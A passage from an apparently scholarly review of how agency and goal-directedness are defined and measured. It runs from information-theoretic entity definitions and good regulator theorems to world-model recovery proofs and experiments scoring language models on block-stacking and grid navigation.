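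Biehl therefore looks for whole histories. He starts with a simple universe in which many variables change step by step under probabilistic laws, with nothing labelled as an agent. A candidate entity is a *pattern*, which assigns values to some of the variables at certain times. It qualifies if every part of it makes the rest more probable. The measure is

min over all divisions of log₂ [ P(whole pattern) / product of P(each part) ],

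and it has to be positive. Dividing by the product compares the pattern with what we would expect if its parts were unrelated.

One of Biehl's test cases has two independent variables, X and Y, that never change. Suppose each starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pattern "X is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has probability ½, while the probabilities of its two parts multiply to ¼, so it scores 1 bit and is an entity. "X is 1 now and Y is 1 now" scores 0. Adding "Y is 1 now" to the first pattern also gives a score of 0, because the new pattern can be divided into an X part and a Y part, which are independent.

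This removes the need for anyone to draw a boundary in space or time, but someone still has to choose the variables. We could describe the same universe using X and Z, where Z is 1 if X and Y match. Z also never changes and is independent of X. In this description, "Z is 1 at both steps" is an entity, and "Y is 1 at both steps" is no longer a pattern, because it does not correspond to fixed values of X and Z. The same ambiguity arose in Garrabrant's factored sets when rain was exactly as likely as sun.

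Biehl also defines actions and perceptions for entities, but not goals. He notes that a soap bubble also counts as an entity, and that the calculation is infeasible for large systems without major approximations. The thesis therefore provides a method for finding candidate agents, but it still needs an account of goals.

### The intrinsic view in 2026

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) report that there is still no consensus on when a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent. They reject accounts that treat agency as a basic feature of life needing no explanation. They also think returning to a stable state is too weak a test, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour. They base the distinction on where a system's standard comes from. A user sets the standard for a thermostat, while a cell's standard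 comes from its own need to keep rebuilding itself. They treat Markov blankets as "derived modeling tools", useful only once something else has identified the organisation that produces the boundary.

In their own theory, López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four properties that other accounts often conflate. *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the structures that hold it together while matter flows through it. *Goal-directedness* means that its activity favours its own survival. The system is an *agent* if it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts its interactions with the environment accordingly. *Open-endedness* is the ability to rebuild the variables and norms that define its future survival. The theory represents an organism as a diagram of the processes that make and assemble its parts, each process having its own time scale. Deleting relations from this diagram produces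 weaker kinds of organisation, which López-Díaz and Gershenson compare without ranking them all on a single scale.

A leading recent defence of intrinsic agency aims to make claims about agency open to experimental refutation, which would be an advance on intuition. But it describes its programme as "scale-explicit", and on its account the causal role assigned to a structure can change with the scale and the phenomenon under study. Its results are therefore also relative to the choice of scale and phenomenon.

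### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues often call the commitments in a frame arbitrary, but needing these commitments does not make them arbitrary. Someone walking forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both velocities are matters of fact, and anyone can convert one to the other by adding or subtracting the train's velocity. The walker's acceleration is the same in both frames as long as the train's velocity is constant.

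Parts of such a system exist for agency. Jiang's success rate for a fixed policy is the same wherever the boundary is drawn. Jiang also gives a condition, admittedly not fully rigorous, under which an analysis of a learning program does not depend on the boundary. Cartesian frames go further, because control of a property carries over between any two levels of detail that can express it. Rescaling the utility function does not change MEG.

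Each of these results covers only one commitment. Nobody has supplied a general rule for deriving the verdict about agency in one frame from the verdict in another when the boundary, variables and principle for recognising goals all differ. Without such a rule, two people can state their frames and understand why they disagree, but can't always work out one answer from the other.

Some frames may also be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help to choose between them, but leave comparing such principles to future work. If some principle ranked frames well, choosing a frame would be no more arbitrary than choosing between two scientific models. So far, the evidence that agency is relative is much stronger than the evidence that it is arbitrary. There is also little evidence that choices can be avoided altogether, since the viability account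 replaces a choice of goals with choices of system, time scale and measure of survival.

### What would settle the dispute

Settling the question would first require specifying which frames are admissible without looking at the verdicts they produce. If every conceivable frame counts, almost anything can be an agent in one frame and not in another, while if only frames that favour organisms count, the intrinsic view is true by definition. Given a reasonable class of frames, a proof that nearly every system is an agent in some of them and not in others would establish that the verdict depends more on the frame than on the system. Proving instead that some systems are agents in all admissible frames would establish most of the intrinsic view, even though each individual measurement would still need a frame.

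Special relativity has a similar mixture of facts that depend on the reference frame and facts that do not. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two events came first, but only if no signal could have travelled from one to the other. They agree on the order of all other pairs. Agency might work the same way, so that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame but whether a mouse is one does not.

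The search that Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could run it in a small simulated world containing cell-like patterns that maintain themselves and others that merely persist. They would repeat it with different measures of survival, different quantities to maximise and different variables to describe the same histories. If the search kept returning the same self-maintaining patterns, with the same boundaries, then what counts as an agent would depend mostly on the system's dynamics. If each change of measure produced a new set of agents, the viability account would be one more frame for describing the system.

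## Whether behaviour is enough to identify an agent

People who share a reference frame can still disagree about what counts as evidence of agency. Most of the definitions so far rely on behaviour, whereas Filan wanted a definition to refer to a system's internal workings. The disagreement matters most when two systems behave identically but work differently inside.

### The lookup table

Suppose a mouse can smell cheese 21 times before it turns, and each smell comes from the correct side four times in five. A *planner* works out from the smells how likely the cheese is to be on each side, compares the expected results of turning left and right, and takes the better turn. A *lookup table* has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 rows, one for each possible sequence of smells, and each row lists the turn the planner would make. A clockwork mouse that follows the table makes the same turns as the planner without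 comparing anything.

The two mice have the same policy, so MEG, the measures of rarity and the comparison of agents with devices all give the same result for both. If the planner also learned from earlier visits, a larger table could reproduce that learning, and Kenton and colleagues' experiments on the surroundings would not distinguish the mice. Both mice meet even Biehl and Virgo's definition, which considers internal states, because the clockwork mouse has to keep track of the smells so far, and we can interpret each sequence of smells as the belief that Bayes's rule would produce from it.

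The case for calling the clockwork mouse an agent is that assuming it wants cheese predicts its turns exactly as well as the same assumption predicts the planner's. For Dennett, this kind of success is what justifies attributing beliefs and desires. Keeping cheese away from either mouse would also require the same precautions.

The case against calling the clockwork mouse an agent is that nothing in it works out where a turn leads. If someone rebuilt the maze so that smells usually came from the wrong side, an engineer could correct the planner by changing one number, but would have to change every row of the mouse's table, because the rows are independent. Somebody did all the planning when they filled in the table, so one could say, as with the thermostat, that the agent is the table together with its maker.

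Which view is more useful depends on what we want to predict. The difference between the mice has no consequences within the range the table covers, but it can matter a great deal outside that range, and inputs soon fall outside the range of a real table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table grows with its number of entries, however efficiently it is encoded, while a program that calculates the answers does not. With 41 smells instead of 21, the table needs about 2.2 trillion rows, but the planner hardly changes. A limit on program length therefore excludes the table once there are enough possible inputs.

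In an open-ended world, a situation must eventually arise for which a finite table has no row. The hidden difference then affects behaviour, though perhaps only in situations nobody has tested. MEG, for example, would not detect it, because it scores a system only in the situations the system normally encounters.

Ruling out lookup tables because of their size still leaves systems that don't plan. A mouse that counts the smells and turns toward the side with more of them behaves exactly like the planner, but it is simpler and never considers the consequences of turning. Inferring a system's structure from its behaviour therefore requires a stronger argument than one about size.

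### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) gives a more exact version. Among the regulators that minimise the outcome's entropy, making it as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a *homomorphic image* of the system. A homomorphic image is a simplified copy that may merge some of the system's states but preserves the structure that remains.

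For the thermostat, "heat when cold" makes the room comfortable every day, so the outcome has zero entropy. Each of the other three rules gives two equally likely outcomes, or 1 bit of entropy. The best regulator therefore heats on cold days and stays off on hot ones, so its signals match the weather.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that this is a very weak sense of "model". They read the theorem as showing only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy. Calling the policy a model adds nothing, and the policy may even be constant. If heating made another room comfortable in any weather, the simplest good regulator would heat it every day, and its "model" would have one state for all weather.

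*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result using a different notion of model. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input. This holds whether the agent regulates its surroundings or its own internal state. Because the observer supplies the model, which may be trivial, the theorem is compatible with the many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model inside.

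Neither theorem can distinguish the lookup table from the planner. Conant and Ashby's theorem requires too little for something to count as a model, and in the newer theorem the observer supplies the model, as with interpretation maps.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues set a harder test by asking whether someone who sees only an agent's choices could work out the true probabilities that govern its environment. If so, the choices must contain that information, whatever the agent is made of.

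The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy takes a history and the goal the agent has been given and returns an action. The theorem also assumes that this policy is deterministic.

A simple goal is to be in one of a given set of states, or to take a given action in one of those states, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may consist of several simple goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its *depth* is the number of simple goals in that sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

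The only rationality the theorem requires of the agent is competence at every goal up to some depth n. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's policy. For n greater than 1,

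|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The mouse on the icy squares, which ends up on the right with probability 0.75 when it chooses right, can illustrate how the extraction works. An experimenter gives the mouse a goal in which its first choice determines how often it must end up on the right in 20 later attempts to go right from the middle square. If it first chooses left, it must end up there at most r times, and if it first chooses right, more than r times. There is no time limit, so it can always return to the middle between attempts.

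| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.79 | more than r |
| 14 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than r |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.41 | at most r |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.23 | at most r |

The experimenter raises r from 0 until the mouse changes its first choice. An ideal mouse changes at 15, which gives an estimate of 15/20 = 0.75. A mouse with a failure rate of 0.4 may choose wrongly at 14 or 15, where the chances are close, but not at 13 or 16. It could first change at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate lies between 0.70 and 0.80. Repeating the procedure for other actions and states recovers the whole environment.

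Longer goals allow more attempts and so give better estimates. For this mouse, the formula limits the error to 0.12 if δ is 0.5 and n is 50, and to 0.04 if n is 500. Even if the mouse achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 500, its policy determines the probability to within 0.09. But if a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error for an ideal agent at depth 50 could still be 0.006, six times the probability, so agents with limited horizons can be ignorant of unlikely events.

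A second theorem shows that if an agent cares only about the next step and acts optimally, its policy places no useful limit on what any single transition probability could be, so the agent need not know these probabilities. If choosing right is the mouse's best way to reach the right square in one step, the mouse will choose right whether this works nearly always or only slightly more often than choosing left.

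Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random movement and repeated the training ten times with different records. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Yet the recovered probabilities had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests that good average performance can be enough for the procedure to work, at least in a small environment.

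*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a result based on average performance from the start. It argues that classical theorems show only that an ideal controller *can* be built from predictions or beliefs, not that it must be. Its tasks resemble bets on the outcome of an action. To keep its average shortfall small, an agent must rarely bet on the less likely outcome, and the paper uses this to prove that the agent must have an internal state that predicts.

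### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent acts deterministically and observes its whole environment, but real agents may act randomly and seldom observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For random policies, the failure rate must be below ½. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, which always gives it at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. Below ½, the experimenter looks for the point at which the agent begins to prefer the other alternative more often than not. With n attempts, which require goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

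√[ 2P(1 − P)L / n ] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[ 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ].

On the ice, with δ = 0.2 and 50 attempts, this limit is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 from Richens and colleagues' formula for a deterministic mouse at the same depth. Random choices therefore make the recovered model less accurate but can't prevent its recovery.

The same bound holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose a mouse with no senses is on the icy squares. If it moves at random for long enough, it will make its 20 attempts to go right from the middle square without knowing when it has made them. Only its first decision matters, and the right choice depends on how likely the attempts are to succeed. If the mouse chooses correctly for every r, its policy must reflect how icy the floor is.

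Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and explains that it depends on the goals referring to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the floor. A penalty for taking too long might also break the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be the best way to reach a state. The theorem therefore does not show that every competent agent with poor senses understands its surroundings.

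Cifuentes also requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals, using only choices between a run of successes and a run of failures. An ideal mouse on the ice prefers four successes in a row (probability 0.32) to one failure (0.25), but prefers one failure to five successes in a row (0.24). If p is the probability of success, these two choices imply that p⁴ ≥ 1 − p and p⁵ ≤ 1 − p, which places p between about 0.72 and 0.755. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below ½, the method's error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

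### What a recoverable model shows

These theorems are much stronger than Conant and Ashby's because the recovered model has to be accurate, but they do not exclude the lookup table. A table that lists an expert planner's action for every combination of goal and history satisfies the definition of a competent agent, so the experimenter can work out from its choices how icy the floor is. The information is spread across the table's rows, and no step in its operation uses it to predict anything.

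Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. They do conclude that a neural network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it runs, must also carry the information in the world model, because the network's policy is a function of them. This leaves open whether the information has the compact form we would expect in a planner.

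The theorems also assume an agent that accepts goals, so they can't identify a system's goal or show that it has one. Richens and colleagues describe three related tasks. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who knows only the policy still faces the problem that different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour.

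A false belief can also make the method fail. A mouse that wrongly thinks the floor is dry will often choose badly and so fail the competence condition. Richens and colleagues show that if we assume instead that the mouse acts competently by the standards of its *own* world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. But this assumes that the mouse has a world model, which is what we wanted to find out.

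Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Pursuing new goals in a fixed environment requires less knowledge. If two variables change together, an agent may predict both perfectly without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone interferes with one of them. An observer can therefore learn more from behavioural tests that change the environment than from tests that change only the goal.

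### Language models stacking blocks

Language models are a practical test of these ideas because they accept instructions and their internal states are often open to inspection. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, begin with behaviour. They argue that most earlier measures mistake ability for goal-directedness, since a system may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not try. Their score for a policy π with abilities c is

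GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]),

where R is the total reward on the task, π₀ acts at random, and the maximum covers every policy π* with the same abilities c. A score of 1 means that the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Random towers average 16 cm, and the tallest possible is 18 cm. The model measures blocks imperfectly, so its abilities would allow an average of 17.6 cm. If it actually averages 17.2 cm, its score is (17.2 − 16)/(17.6 − 16) = 0.75.

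The researchers used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, in sets of three, four and five. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four tasks:

- *Information Gathering*: build the tallest tower of two blocks, using the noisy measurements.
- *Cognitive Effort*: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
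- *Plan and Execute*: build those two towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined*: do the same without being given the heights.

The researchers estimated a model's abilities by giving it the parts of each task separately. For Information Gathering, they asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers in which a builder with errors of that size always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is their estimate of what the model could have achieved.

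Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. They plot the scores instead of listing them. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on Information Gathering and the Combined task their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

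Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. In a run of Information Gathering, the same model measured the two tallest of four blocks four times each and built the best tower.

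Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the shortfall. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length was not the main cause.

The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, and in a roughly similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Encouragement made only a moderate difference. On Information Gathering, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

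These results are good evidence that models differ in how consistently they pursue an assigned goal, at least in this setting, but weaker evidence about motivation. Knowing when another measurement is worthwhile may itself be an ability, and the separate subtasks do not test it because they specify what the model should concentrate on. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed the right general approach. They also note that developers may have trained the models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal.

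The erratic thermostat's score depends on our estimate of its ability. It keeps the room comfortable nine days in ten, and a random thermostat does so half the time. It scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if we think it could be right every day, but 1 if we think nine days in ten is the best it can do. The score uses only behaviour, so a lookup table with the same responses as a language model would get the same score on every task.

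### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence about GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose activations researchers can inspect. The model received a grid as text, with its position, the walls and a goal square marked, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

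They first compared the model's moves with those of an optimal policy. In 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in 15 × 15 grids. All its moves were optimal in grids without walls, but only 66.6% were in the mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. The model was therefore responding to the layout of the task rather than following a habit such as preferring the right-hand side.

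Other grids tested whether the model could take an intermediate step to reach its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour supports the claim that it was trying to reach the goal square, but not that this was its only goal.

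To examine the model's internals, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. Each probe took the coordinates of a square and the activations from just before the model began to reason, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It reliably found the goal and the agent, but often marked neighbouring squares as well. Its single best prediction for each was on average less than two squares from the true position, even in the largest grids.

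The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given the map the probe recovered. The table shows some of the results.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the true map | Moves optimal on the recovered map | Mistakes that were optimal on the recovered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
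| Mazes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistaken moves were optimal on the recovered map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these two causes, but the evidence for the conclusion is modest. With only four moves, and often more than one of them optimal, some mistakes would match a slightly wrong map by coincidence. The true map also explains the moves better than the recovered one in nearly every condition. The recovered map does better when it can include several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

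Probes can also mislead. Richens and colleagues warn that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it may be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. Here the information is present but hard to extract. A simple linear probe was right for only 39.1% of squares in 11 × 11 grids, whereas a more complex one was right for 75.7%.

Another probe was used to predict the model's coming moves from its activations. It identified the next move 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% from those recorded before. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activations recorded before the reasoning. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, though paths with long straight stretches are easier to guess than random ones. The activations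 seem to contain some information about the model's later moves, but not a detailed plan that this probe could read.

The researchers also tried grids in which the model could see only nearby squares. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable OpenAI model, avoided the walls but still retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Since these failures could come from either poor ability or weak pursuit of the goal, the researchers left these grids for future work. Both studies predate the leading models of October 2026, so their results may not apply to current systems.

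### Changing the inside

A probe shows that information is present. To test whether the system uses it, an experimenter can change the activations and watch what happens. Editing one row of the lookup table changes one response, but if a planner stores its goal in one place, changing that goal should redirect its moves from every starting position, along sensible routes to the new goal.

The grid study included a preliminary version of this experiment. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those it produced for a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it gave its answer. Replacing a single layer's activations had no effect at the kind of position where the probes had found the map. The model may store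 the same information in several places, or the probes may have found a copy that it does not use. The study therefore supports the claim that the model represents the goal's position internally, but does not establish that it uses this representation to choose its moves.

Some researchers doubt that internal evidence can ever replace behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues, by analogy with neuroscience, that understanding a language model requires studying its behaviour across the contexts in which it operates. In the grid study, for example, the probes learned to find the goal because the researchers had already labelled one square "goal", much as Xu and Rivera's classifiers depended on labels from their training methods. A model avoiding that square would also need to represent its location, so only the model's moves show whether it is seeking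 the square or avoiding it.
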